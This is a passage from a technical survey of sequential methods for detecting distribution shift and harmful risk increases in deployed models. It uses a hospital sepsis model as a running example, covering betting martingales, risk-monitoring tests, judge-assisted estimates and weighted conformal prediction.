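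Liu and colleagues removed these settings by treating the bet as an investment. The gambler can hold cash, an "up" asset that pays off when scores rise, or a "down" asset that pays off when they fall. A bet of 0.3 is the same as investing 30% of wealth in the up asset and keeping the rest in cash. They use a universal portfolio, a 1991 method that spreads money over every fixed mix of the three assets and leaves it there, so the mixes that have done well come to hold most of the wealth. After m patients, this strategy has at least 1/(2m + 1) of the wealth of the best fixed mix, whatever the data. Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio with every patient, funding each from the slowly shrinking shares of a single stake.

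If the band holds for the reference set, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Averaged over all reference sets, the chance is at most α + (1 − α)δ. In the paper's simulations, α is 5% and δ is 10%, so this bound is 14.5%. A hospital that wants at most 5% overall could set both to 2.5%, which widens the band from 0.039 to 0.047.

The proof assumes that scores are independent and continuous, and that all scores after the change come from one new distribution. It also assumes that the change moves the average of u by more than the band's width. If Δ is the excess, the expected delay is bounded by a multiple of

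(ln(1/α) + ln(1/Δ) + ln t₀) / Δ²,

apart from smaller terms, where t₀ is the number of normal patients before the change. This formula describes how the delay grows but is useless for predicting it. For a jump of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal observations, the full bound is about 15,700 observations, while the measured median was 54.

The table shows more median delays from the simulations. The scores came from a normal distribution whose mean either jumped by one standard deviation or drifted upwards by 0.015 standard deviations per observation.

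| Change | Normal observations first | Restarted portfolios | Method of Shaer and colleagues | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Jump | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Jump | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Drift | 0 | 65 | 64 | 67 |
| Drift | 600 | 81 | 98 | 104 |
| Drift | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |

The advantage comes almost entirely from late changes, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. After 8,000 clean photographs, the new method detected artificial corruptions such as blur after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. Within 100 images it detected 82% of the corruptions, while the older methods detected none. False-alarm rates stayed below 5%, except that the growing-pool method reached 10% with the largest reference set.

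The fast version of the algorithm uses memory that grows with the square of the number of observations. Liu and colleagues estimate that a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can handle roughly 20,000 observations, or 20 days of data at our hospital. A slower version needs about a tenth of the memory. The hospital could also give the monitor one average score per hour, so that 20,000 observations would cover more than two years. But the monitor would then need 1,000 hours of reference data, about six weeks, and short faults would be harder to detect.

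### Predicting the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also keep the reference set fixed, but they avoid the tax by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on each other. Suppose the scores of 99 reference patients divide the number line into 100 gaps. The first new patient is equally likely to land in any gap, so the chance of landing in the top one is 1/100. If that happens, the top gap is probably wider than average, and the second patient's chance of landing there rises to 2/101. In general, with n reference patients, the chance that patient t lands in gap j is

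(1 + number of earlier patients in gap j) / (n + t).

This is true for any distribution of scores as long as nothing has changed. The proof treats the width of each gap, which is the share of normal patients whose scores fall in it, as unknown. Before any new patients arrive, every combination of widths that adds up to 1 is equally likely. Each arrival updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the formula gives the expected width of the gap.

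The gambler can therefore calculate the fair price of any bet on the next rank. Kuang and Xia choose a function of the rank, called a feature, and subtract its predicted average to get a payoff Z_t. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ_t Z_t, where the online Newton step sets the bet size λ_t from earlier ranks. An "order" feature, u − 0.5, grows when scores rise, while a "dispersion" feature, |2u − 1| − 0.5, grows when scores move away from the middle in either direction. Splitting the stake between the two features covers both kinds of change with little loss.

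The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for any number of reference patients, with no extra δ. But this is an average over possible reference sets, so an unlucky set can have a higher rate. Kuang and Xia prove that no test can do much better without an exception like δ. If a test limited false alarms to 5% for every reference set and every distribution, its chance of detecting a real change would also be at most 5%. This is because any reference set could, by an extraordinary coincidence, have come from a population almost identical to the new one, so the test could never rule out that nothing had changed.

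Their experiments measured how many observations each method needed to detect 80% of changes. In nine simulated settings, the order feature needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the method of Shaer and colleagues. The gap was much larger with small reference sets. With 20 clean reference images, the order feature needed 28 corrupted images and the growing-pool method needed 176, while the method of Shaer and colleagues did not reach 80% within 5,000. With so few reference images, that method's band has a half-width of about 0.3, so the tax removes most of what a bet could gain.

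Kuang and Xia also found that the earlier method raises false alarms when many values are tied. They gave it a stream of zeros and ones, each equally likely, with 1,000 reference values from the same source. It raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, compared with 3.4% for the order feature. In this stream, u is about 0.5 for a zero and 1 for a one, so it averages 0.75 although nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues calculate u in the same way and assume continuous scores. A hospital whose scores are whole numbers should therefore break ties at random before using either method.

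The new construction doesn't remove contamination completely. Shifted patients never enter the reference set, but their ranks enter the prediction for the next patient. If the change is present at launch, the expected payoff at the t-th patient shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t) under Kuang and Xia's formula, where n is the number of reference records. With 1,000 reference records, it halves after about 1,000 patients, as fast as the signal from a growing pool does.

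Neither paper tests the other's method, but both use the method of Shaer and colleagues as a baseline. For a jump of two standard deviations after 4,000 normal observations, the restarted portfolios reduced the median delay from 122 to 30. The order feature reduced the time to 80% detection from 147 to 113. These are different measures, but that doesn't explain such a large difference in improvement. Restarted portfolios seem the better choice for a hospital with 1,000 or more reference records and a long time to wait, and predictive ranks for one with only a few dozen. It should also be possible to combine them, since the proof for predictive ranks allows a gambler to bet nothing until a chosen starting time, and an average of valid martingales is also valid.

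### Comparison with sliding windows

Many monitoring systems instead compare a window of recent inputs with the reference data. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value. With 1,000 reference patients and a window of 200, a difference of 0.105 is significant at the 5% level in a single test. If the hospital repeats the test every hour for a year and divides the 5% among all the tests, the threshold rises to about 0.20.

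The shift in the worked example changes one of these shares from 50% to 80%, so the difference grows to 0.30 as patients from the new population fill the window. It reaches 0.20 after about 130 shifted patients. Betting with a shared stake and the same 5% allowance takes about 106 shifted patients to detect the shift when it follows 100,000 normal patients. The betting test is slightly faster and its guarantee holds indefinitely, but its bets happened to suit this shift.

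The window test has no losses to recover, and it can detect changes in spread as well as in the average. But the hospital has to choose the window's length in advance. With a window of 50 patients, the corrected threshold is about 0.37, so the test would usually miss the shift. With 1,000 patients, the threshold is 0.11, which makes smaller shifts detectable but delays the alarm for this one to about 380 patients.

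Comparisons between methods can also depend on what data each one receives. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a betting test appeared to outperform the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when few inputs had shifted, but the paper attributes this to the reference information each test was given.

### Changes that go unnoticed

Small shifts take a long time to detect by any method, because halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the delay. If an infection raised the share of p-values below 0.5 from 50% to 51%, a gambler who started betting the day the shift began and always made the best possible bet would need about 15,000 patients, or 15 days, to reach a wealth of 20.

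With a fixed reference set, waiting longer may not help at all. New patients eventually reveal the new distribution exactly, but they add nothing to what the hospital knows about the old one. For normally distributed scores that shift by μ standard deviations at launch, Kuang and Xia prove that no distribution-free test can detect the change with a probability above

Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645),

at a 5% false-alarm rate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, this ceiling is 26% with 100 reference patients and 94% with 1,000. The tax makes the method of Liu and colleagues less sensitive than that. With 1,000 reference records and a band of 0.039, its wealth grows only if normally distributed scores shift by more than about 0.14 standard deviations.

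The same band can hide a severe problem that affects few people. If a fault gave 7% of patients the highest possible score, the average of u would rise by only 0.035, so wealth would not grow. Testing each record for outliers would be a better way to find this fault. A fault that affects everyone but lasts only an hour reaches about 42 patients, fewer than most of the rules in the example need to detect it.

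Symmetrical changes can also go undetected. Kuang and Xia simulated a shift that increased the standard deviation of the scores by 50% without moving their centre. The order feature and the method of Shaer and colleagues detected almost none of these changes within 1,000 observations, because unusually high scores cancelled out unusually low ones. The dispersion feature detected nearly all of them. For every feature, though, some other changes leave its average the same.

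The published results on gradual change don't apply to slow drift. The slowest drift in both sets of simulations would move scores by 15 standard deviations in a day at our hospital. Scores that drifted by 0.001 standard deviations a day would need more than four months to leave the band. If the hospital replaced its reference data with recent patients every three months, the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, even though the scores would move by more than a third of a standard deviation in a year. A window test that compares this week with last week has the same problem. The hospital should therefore continue to test against its original reference set, even after it starts using a newer one.

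A monitor can also raise alarms that are correct but unwanted. If patients who arrive at night are sicker than those who arrive by day, the stream was never exchangeable, and the martingale can grow as its bets adapt to the pattern. Subtracting the usual average for the hour from each score removes most of this pattern. Prinster and colleagues also reweight the martingale so that it adapts to mild covariate shifts. The hospital still has to test the model's losses to detect a concept shift that doesn't show in the inputs.

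## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A stream monitor can show that the patients have changed, but not whether the model now makes more mistakes. The clinic for students could correctly trigger an alarm even though it would raise coverage. The strain that is severe in children would not trigger an input monitor, even though the model would miss more and more cases. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's risk above a stated tolerance, and the hospital has to test the risk itself to detect that reliably.

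### How a shift can be harmless

Suppose the hospital turns the model's probabilities into alerts, with an alert raised for 80% of patients who develop sepsis and 10% of those who don't. On an ordinary day, the model misses 8 of the 40 septic patients and raises 96 false alerts among the other 960, an error rate of 10.4%. In the bad winter, with 80 cases a day, it misses 16 patients and raises 92 false alerts. The error rate rises only to 10.8%, so by this measure the doubling of sepsis cases is almost harmless.

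The result depends heavily on the choice of loss. If the model stopped raising alerts for septic patients, the error rate would still be only 13.6%, because septic patients are rare. The hospital should therefore give missed cases more weight in the loss, or monitor the share of septic patients missed as a separate risk.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, shows that the same kind of shift can help or hurt. In one simulation, two classes overlap, and the classifier is optimal when 25% of cases belong to the first class. Its error rate at that share is about 13%, according to the paper's formula. The error rate drops to 9% if the share falls to 10%, and climbs to 26% if the share rises to 75%.

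Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales on two slow drifts in this simulation, using scores that reflected the classifier's performance. In one drift, the share of the first class rose from 10% to 45%, and the error rate averaged about 13%, the same as on the original data. In the other, the share rose from 50% to 85%, and the error rate averaged about 24%. The martingales behaved similarly in both because they test whether the data are exchangeable rather than whether the error rate exceeds a limit.

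### Testing the risk itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that compares the current risk with the original one:

1. Choose a loss with a known minimum and maximum, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and a tolerance, which is the increase in risk that the hospital will accept.
2. Use labelled reference data (data with known outcomes) to compute an upper confidence bound on the original risk. The chance that this bound is too low is at most δ_S.
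3. As outcomes arrive, keep computing a lower confidence bound on the risk since launch. This bound must be time-uniform, which means that the chance of its ever being too high is at most δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising one is at most δ_S + δ_T. This holds for any type of shift, provided the cases are independent. The loss must have a maximum because a very rare, very large loss could dominate the true risk without appearing in the sample.

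The lower bounds in step 3 form a one-sided confidence sequence, which the hospital can build by betting. For each possible value m of the risk, a gambler bets that the true risk is higher than m. With a bet of size 1, each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2 − m, and each correct decision multiplies it by 1 − m. The lower bound is the smallest m whose gambler has not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ_T. By Ville's inequality, the gambler whose m equals the true risk has at most a δ_T chance of ever reaching that wealth, so the bound stays at or below the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ_T.

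For example, the hospital sets δ_S and δ_T to 2.5% each and accepts an increase of 5 percentage points. There are 104 errors among its 1,000 reference patients, a rate of 10.4%. In the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the upper bound from 1,000 cases was about 2.5 points above the estimate. A similar margin here gives an upper bound of about 13%, so the hospital raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds 18%. After launch, the first 200 outcomes include 60 errors. The gambler for m = 20% then has a wealth of about 56, more than the 40 required, while the gambler for m = 21% has about 7. The lower bound is therefore between 20% and 21%, which is above 18%, and the hospital raises an alarm.

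This betting bound assumes that the risk has been constant since launch. If the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average risk so far, which is tighter when the losses vary little. In one simulation, the share of the first class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points after every 200 cases, and the test consistently detected the harmful increase.

They also tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Clean images did not degrade performance, and some distortions were harmless too. Of the distortions shown, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest to a human reader. The result held for five separately trained networks.

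In another experiment, prediction sets for photographs had a target coverage of 90%, and the test treated a 5-point drop in coverage as harmful. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently caused alarms. The lighter fog was also visible in the images, so a sensitive input monitor could have raised an alarm for it.

### Betting against a fixed limit

The hospital may care more about an absolute limit than about the increase since launch. If it will not accept an error rate above 15%, it doesn't need to estimate the original risk, and one gambler is enough. Timans and colleagues multiply the gambler's wealth after each outcome by

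1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the loss, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.15 and λ = 1, an error multiplies wealth by 1.85 and a correct decision by 0.85. The bet is fair when the error rate is exactly 15%, since 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, and it loses money on average when the error rate is lower. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%.

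If the true error rate is 30%, the typical growth in log wealth per outcome is

0.3 × ln 1.85 + 0.7 × ln 0.85 = 0.0708.

Wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0708, or 42, labelled cases. Suppose a doctor must read a patient's notes to decide whether the patient had sepsis, and has time to do so for only one patient in ten. Getting 42 labelled cases then requires about 420 patients, which means ten hours of admissions plus a day or more for outcomes to become known.

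The doctor must choose the patients to review at random. Reviewing only patients with an alert would reveal false alerts but no missed cases, and reviewing only cases that drew complaints would make the model look worse than it is.

A bet of 1 suits an error rate of 30% but fails for smaller increases because wealth grows only if the error rate exceeds about 21%. The table compares this bet with the best constant bet for each error rate, which the hospital could not know in advance.

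| True error rate | Labelled cases with a bet of 1 | Labelled cases with the best bet | Patients with the best bet, if one in ten is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Usually no alarm | About 2,000 | About 20,000 |
| 20% | Usually no alarm | About 330 | About 3,300 |
| 30% | 42 | 42 | About 420 |
| 50% | 13 | 9 | About 90 |

Timans and colleagues adjust the bet using the mean and variance of earlier losses. The bet is zero while the observed mean is below the limit and grows as the mean rises above it. At a steady error rate of 30%, the bet settles at about 0.65. An alarm would then take about 50 cases instead of 42, but the hospital doesn't have to guess the size of the increase.

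Even a correct alarm doesn't always mean the model has become worse. Timans and colleagues cite an argument by van Amsterdam and colleagues that an effective model should change the world it operates in. If a sepsis model's alerts lead to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, those alerts will appear in the records as false positives. A hospital should therefore check how treatment has changed before it replaces the model.

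### Average risk and current risk

When the distribution keeps changing, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the running risk, which is the average risk of all predictions since launch. Timans and colleagues test whether the current risk has exceeded the limit at any time. The two risks differ widely when a model fails after a long period of good performance.

Suppose the error rate is 10.4% for 100 days and then jumps to 30%. The current risk exceeds the 15% limit immediately, but the running risk takes another 31 days to exceed it. A test of the running risk should not raise an alarm before then, even if the hospital knows every outcome. If the error rate had been 10.4% for a year before the jump, the wait would be 112 days. If it returned to 10.4% after one week at 30%, following the original 100 days, the running risk would reach only 11.7%, so the week would never count as a violation.

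Testing the current risk doesn't guarantee a quick alarm either, because the gambler first has to win back the money lost before the change. After the 100 good days, winning it back would take about 115 days at the higher error rate, with a constant bet of 1 and 100 labelled cases a day.

The adjustable bet of Timans and colleagues avoids most of this loss, but it would react slowly to the jump if it were based on an average over the whole history. They instead set the bet using a sliding window of recent cases, such as the last 50. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the bet still depends only on past data. The wealth must still include every past bet, since dropping old losses would weaken the guarantee by giving the gambler repeated chances to reach 20.

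As another remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, much as CUSUM starts a new gambler with every patient. This guarantees the hospital a minimum average time to a false alarm, but doesn't limit the chance of ever having one.

A test of the current risk seems better for deciding whether to keep using the model today. But an alarm means only that the risk exceeded the limit at some point, so the hospital has to check recent outcomes to see whether the risk is still too high. The running risk is better for judging the total harm over a trial.

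### Monitoring many thresholds at once

When the error rate exceeds the limit, a different alert threshold might bring it back down. Timans and colleagues monitor a set of candidate thresholds by giving each its own gambler. Once the hospital knows a patient's outcome, it can work out whether each threshold would have produced the right decision, so one outcome updates every gambler. This assumes that the alert didn't change the outcome. The hospital removes a threshold when its gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. If no thresholds remain, the model itself needs an update.

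They applied this to an outlier detector for photographs, with an error limit of 10% and a false-alarm limit of 10% for each threshold. As the share of outliers rose in steps of 5 points, the set of remaining thresholds gradually shrank to nothing. Comparing the observed average error with the error limit, without allowing for chance, also tracked the true risk well, but it removed too many thresholds before they had violated that limit. The betting method kept false alarms within their limit but took longer to detect violations.

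Natural changes produced a similar result. A model learned to classify land use from satellite images taken between 2002 and 2012, and the monitor tracked the model's prediction sets on images from 2013 to 2017. The miss rate fell slightly in the second year, then rose sharply. The betting method had the shortest detection delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee.

Timans and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers each threshold separately. With 20 safe thresholds and a 5% limit for each, the hospital could mistakenly remove up to one of them on average. It could protect all 20 together by requiring a wealth of 400 instead of 20. In the example with a 30% error rate, this would increase the delay from 42 labelled cases to about 85.

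That correction still wouldn't justify picking a threshold from those that remain. The guarantee limits the chance of removing a safe threshold, but an unsafe one also remains until there is enough evidence against it. After only ten labelled cases, nearly all thresholds might remain. If the hospital keeps switching to the one with the lowest observed error, it will tend to choose a threshold whose observed error is low by chance. Timans and colleagues suggest preferring a threshold that has remained for a long time, but this rule of thumb has no guarantee.

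If the distribution never changed, the hospital could instead bet that a threshold's risk is below the limit. Winning would be evidence that the threshold is safe, and that conclusion would continue to hold. Under an unknown shift, last month's evidence can't show that a threshold will be safe tomorrow.

### A few outcomes and many model judgments

With one labelled patient in ten, the tests so far ignore the other nine. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use these patients by asking a second model to supply the missing labels. The second model acts as a judge, and the real outcomes correct its mistakes. At each step, the estimated risk is

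η × (judge's error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (judge's error rate on labelled cases),

where the "judge's error rate" is the share of the deployed model's decisions that the judge considers wrong, and η sets how much weight the judge receives.

For example, a second model, the judge, reads the notes of all 1,000 patients in a day, and a doctor reviews 100 of them. The judge flags the sepsis model as wrong for 20% of the 900 unreviewed patients. Among the 100 reviewed patients, the judge finds 18 errors and the doctor finds 27. With η = 1, the estimate is 20 + 27 − 18 = 29%. If the judge misses errors, it misses them at the same average rate in both groups, so subtracting its result for the reviewed patients removes the bias.

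A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the true error rate is 30%, and the judge marks 20% of decisions as wrong and is correct about nine in ten of these. With the doctor's reviews alone, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. Adding the judge with weight η = 1 reduces this to 3.8, and the best weight, about 0.68, reduces it to 3.6. With the best weight, the 100 reviews give about the same precision as 163 reviews without a judge.

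Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but it requires real labels at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution. The method could therefore fail if doctors reviewed only the sickest patients, because the judge's errors on them might differ from its errors on other patients.

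The experiments showed useful but modest gains. In an image-classification experiment with increasing noise, each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the test that used only labelled images. A method without any new labels raised no alarm during the experiment. These tests permitted a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and lowering it would lengthen the delays.

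A second experiment monitored a language model that answered questions. The true risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the test that used only labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five judges and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The best judge shortened the delay between the crossing and the alarm by about a third.

An inaccurate judge can also delay the alarm. Adding and subtracting the judge's verdicts widens the range of possible estimates, which widens the confidence bound unless the judge reduces the variance enough to compensate. If the verdicts have a fixed weight of 1, the method could be slower than using labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best weight from earlier data, which keeps the guarantee valid and gives an uninformative judge little weight.

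They also extend the method to cases where labels arrive only at some steps. For the steps in between, they use a bound based entirely on unlabelled data, so the extension's guarantee again depends on an assumption about the judge's errors.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy

Suppose two hospitals use the same model and receive patients with identical records. At the first, the model is wrong for 10% of patients. At the second, a new strain has changed the outcomes of another 20% of patients, so the model is wrong for 30%. The records and predictions are the same at both hospitals, so any calculation based only on them gives the same estimate of accuracy. That estimate must be off by at least 10 percentage points at one hospital.

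The same argument applies to alarms. If a rule uses only the records and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the first hospital, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the failure at the second. A second model can help only if it receives information about outcomes, such as notes written later in the patient's stay, or if the hospital assumes something about how the outcomes can change.

With such an assumption, unlabelled data can be useful. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a monitor without labels can detect shifts other than covariate shift, particularly if its designers can make assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), for example, assumes that any change is a label shift.

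Under that assumption, our hospital can infer the number of sepsis cases from the number of alerts. On an ordinary day, 128 patients have an alert. If the number rises to 156, label shift implies that 80 patients have sepsis and that the error rate is 10.8%. But the number of alerts would also be 156 if there were still 40 sepsis cases and a new laboratory analyser had increased the false alerts from 96 to 124. The error rate would then be 13.2%. The hospital can't tell from the alert count alone which explanation is right.

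### Predicting errors without new outcomes

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, make a different assumption and train a second model, called an error estimator, to predict from a case's inputs how large the main model's error will be. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting outcomes, for instance when the main model performs badly on a recognisable group of patients.

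Amoukou and colleagues use the error estimator only to separate cases with high errors from cases with low ones, because averaging the estimated errors would require the estimator to be accurate. They search labelled data from before deployment for a cut-off on the true error and another on the estimated error. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have low true errors, they choose the one that catches the largest share of high errors.

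In our hospital, suppose the estimator originally flags 7.5% of all patients, made up of 6% for whom the model is wrong and 1.5% for whom it is right. During deployment, the flagged share rises to 22.5%. The hospital subtracts the original 1.5% of false flags and concludes that the model is now wrong for at least 21% of patients. The full test also subtracts margins for sampling error and uses a time-uniform bound on the average share flagged since launch.

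This conclusion requires that the share of all patients who are falsely flagged, averaged over the time since launch, is no larger than it was originally. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this condition always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. If it holds, the chance of ever having a false alarm is limited as it is in the labelled test.

The assumption can fail even when the estimator is as reliable as before. If one flag in five is false both before and after the shift, but there are now three times as many flags, false flags have risen from 1.5% to 4.5% of patients. The true lower limit on the error rate is then 18%, not 21%. The method fails more seriously if a hospital starts to admit patients whose records are complicated but whom the model handles well. All the extra flags could then be false, which would cause a false alarm.

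The estimator also misses any harmful shift that leaves the records unchanged, because it uses only the inputs.

The method worked fairly well in experiments even though the estimators were poor, typically explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors. Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four data sets by removing some groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so these figures measure how well each test agreed with its labelled version.

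Natural shifts were harder to detect. Models trained on 2014 census data from one US state predicted incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 1% of them.

These results come from a more sensitive version of the test. It compares the current share of correctly flagged errors with the original share (6% in our example) instead of the original error rate (10.4%). This version can raise a false alarm if the estimator starts to flag a larger proportion of the errors while their total number stays the same.

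When the error estimator raises an alarm, the hospital could collect more outcomes. If doctors then reviewed three randomly chosen patients in ten instead of one, the betting test would need about 140 patients, not 420, to detect an error rate of 30%. The hospital should continue the ordinary reviews when there is no alarm, because only these reviews can detect shifts that don't show in the inputs.

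## Reweighting the reference data after a shift

Coverage fell from 95% to 89% after the care-home contract because the hospital was still using a threshold calculated from a younger population. The hospital could collect a new reference set, but it would have to wait for the outcomes. If only the mix of patients has changed, it can keep its existing reference set and give the older patients more weight. This requires no new outcomes, so the hospital can start as soon as the change is clear.

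### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each reference patient a weight equal to the density ratio,

w(x) = (density of x among new patients) / (density of x among reference patients).

The share of patients under 70 fell from 80% to 40%, so each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5. The share of older patients rose from 20% to 60%, so each of them gets a weight of 3. In a reference set of 1,000, the 800 younger patients have a total weight of 400 and the 200 older ones have 600, which matches the new age mix.

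The weighted threshold is set so that 5% of the total weight is above it, rather than 5% of the reference patients as with the ordinary threshold. At the old threshold of 0.70, 16 younger and 34 older reference patients score higher. Their weight is 16 × 0.5 + 34 × 3 = 110 out of 1,000, or 11%, which matches the hospital's miss rate after the contract. If only 4 younger and 16 older reference patients score above 0.80, their weight is 4 × 0.5 + 16 × 3 = 50, or 5%, so the hospital raises the threshold to 0.80. The prediction sets then include every answer with a probability of at least 0.20 instead of 0.30, and more patients get both answers.

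The exact calculation also includes the new patient and treats their score as infinite because it isn't known yet. If this patient is older, they add 3 to the total weight, which raises the threshold very slightly. A new patient with a weight above about 53 would make up more than 5% of the total, so the prediction set would have to contain both answers.

### Why the weights restore coverage

Suppose we mix one new patient's record with the reference records and erase the dates. Under exchangeability, each record is equally likely to be the new one. After the contract, an older patient's record is more likely to be the new one than a younger patient's. With two records from younger patients, each weighted 0.5, and one from an older patient, weighted 3, the older patient's record is the new one with probability 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 3), or 75%.

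The proof generalises this calculation. Let f be the old density of the inputs and g the new one. If patient i is the new one, the likelihood of all the inputs is

g(xᵢ) × (product of f(xⱼ) over the other patients) = w(xᵢ) × (product of f(xⱼ) over all patients).

The product on the right is the same whichever patient is new. The probabilities of the outcomes given the inputs are also the same, because covariate shift doesn't change them. These factors cancel, so the probability that patient i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the weights. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 95%. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change this result, because the constant also cancels.

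Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by sampling some test cases more often than others, so they knew the true weights. The target coverage was 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee still holds only on average over reference sets. Weighting makes an unlucky threshold more likely, because the threshold depends mainly on the patients with large weights.

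### Effective sample size

A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose the hospital had collected its 1,000 reference patients on wards with few older people, so that 900 were under 70 and 100 were 70 or older. If 55% of new patients are 70 or older, the weights are 0.45/0.90 = 0.5 for younger patients and 0.55/0.10 = 5.5 for older ones. The weights sum to 450 + 550 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 225 + 3,025 = 3,250. The effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. With the original 800 younger and 200 older patients, and 60% of new patients aged 70 or older, the effective sample size would be 500.

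With 308 patients instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of coverage rises from 0.7 to about 1.2 percentage points. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the formula as a heuristic, though it predicted the spread well in their experiment. It can underestimate the spread when the heavily weighted patients account for most of the misses. For example, if the sets miss 8% of outcomes for older patients and 1.3% for younger ones, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points instead of 1.2.

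A high-probability guarantee can be harder to get. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group becomes 21 times as common and everyone else has a weight of about 0.99. Under a bound based on the largest weight, 1,000 reference patients count as only 48, although the effective sample size is roughly 800. The paper also shows that the weighted threshold can give a high-probability guarantee if developers aim for a higher coverage level than they need.

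### The counterpart for label shift

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applies the same idea when outcome frequencies change. The weight depends on the outcome instead of the inputs. In the bad winter, the share of patients with sepsis rises from 4% to 8%, so a reference patient with sepsis gets a weight of 2 and one without it gets 0.92/0.96, or about 0.96.

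The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the hospital tests each possible outcome using the weight the patient would have if that outcome were true. With 40 septic patients among 1,000, reweighting reduces the effective sample size only slightly, to 960.

Podkopaev and Ramdas need only unlabelled cases from the new population to estimate the weights. Our hospital could estimate them from the rise in alerts, which it has already used to estimate the number of sepsis cases. Using a separate threshold for each outcome instead would avoid the need for weights.

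### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

A patient has dozens of measurements, and estimating two densities over all of them would be difficult. Tibshirani and colleagues avoid this by training a classifier to distinguish new patients from reference patients. If it gives an input x a probability p(x) of being new, the estimated weight is the odds,

p(x) / (1 − p(x)).

Suppose the hospital trains the classifier on 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 new ones. Of the 800 patients aged 70 or older, 600 are new, so p = 0.75 and the odds are 3. Of the 1,200 younger patients, 400 are new, so the odds are 400/800 = 0.5. These odds are the correct weights. With only 500 new patients, all the odds would be half as large, which makes no difference.

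In the experiment on wing noise, two kinds of classifier, logistic regression and a random forest, produced weights that gave 91.0% coverage. This was a fairly easy test because there were only five inputs and the true ratio had the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes put the probability that a case was new at exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

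*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that, for large samples, estimated weights can even be slightly better than the true ones. Suppose a reference set happens to contain 220 older patients instead of 200. The true weights of 3 and 0.5 would give them 660/1,050, or 63%, of the total weight. Weights based on the actual counts would give them the correct 60%.

If the hospital knows that its inputs changed for a simple reason, it may not need to compare all the measurements. For example, if the only change is that more patients live in care homes, it can weight the reference patients by whether they live in one. This requires current care home residents to be similar to the residents in the reference data, and the other patients to be similar to the non-residents. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest the same approach for a hospital that cannot share a sensitive attribute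 of its patients but can report how common it is.

### What an estimation error costs

If the weights are wrong, the method still guarantees coverage for the population they describe. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) credits Lei and Candès (2021) with using this fact to bound the loss of coverage on the true new population. The loss is at most the total variation distance between that population and the one the weights describe.

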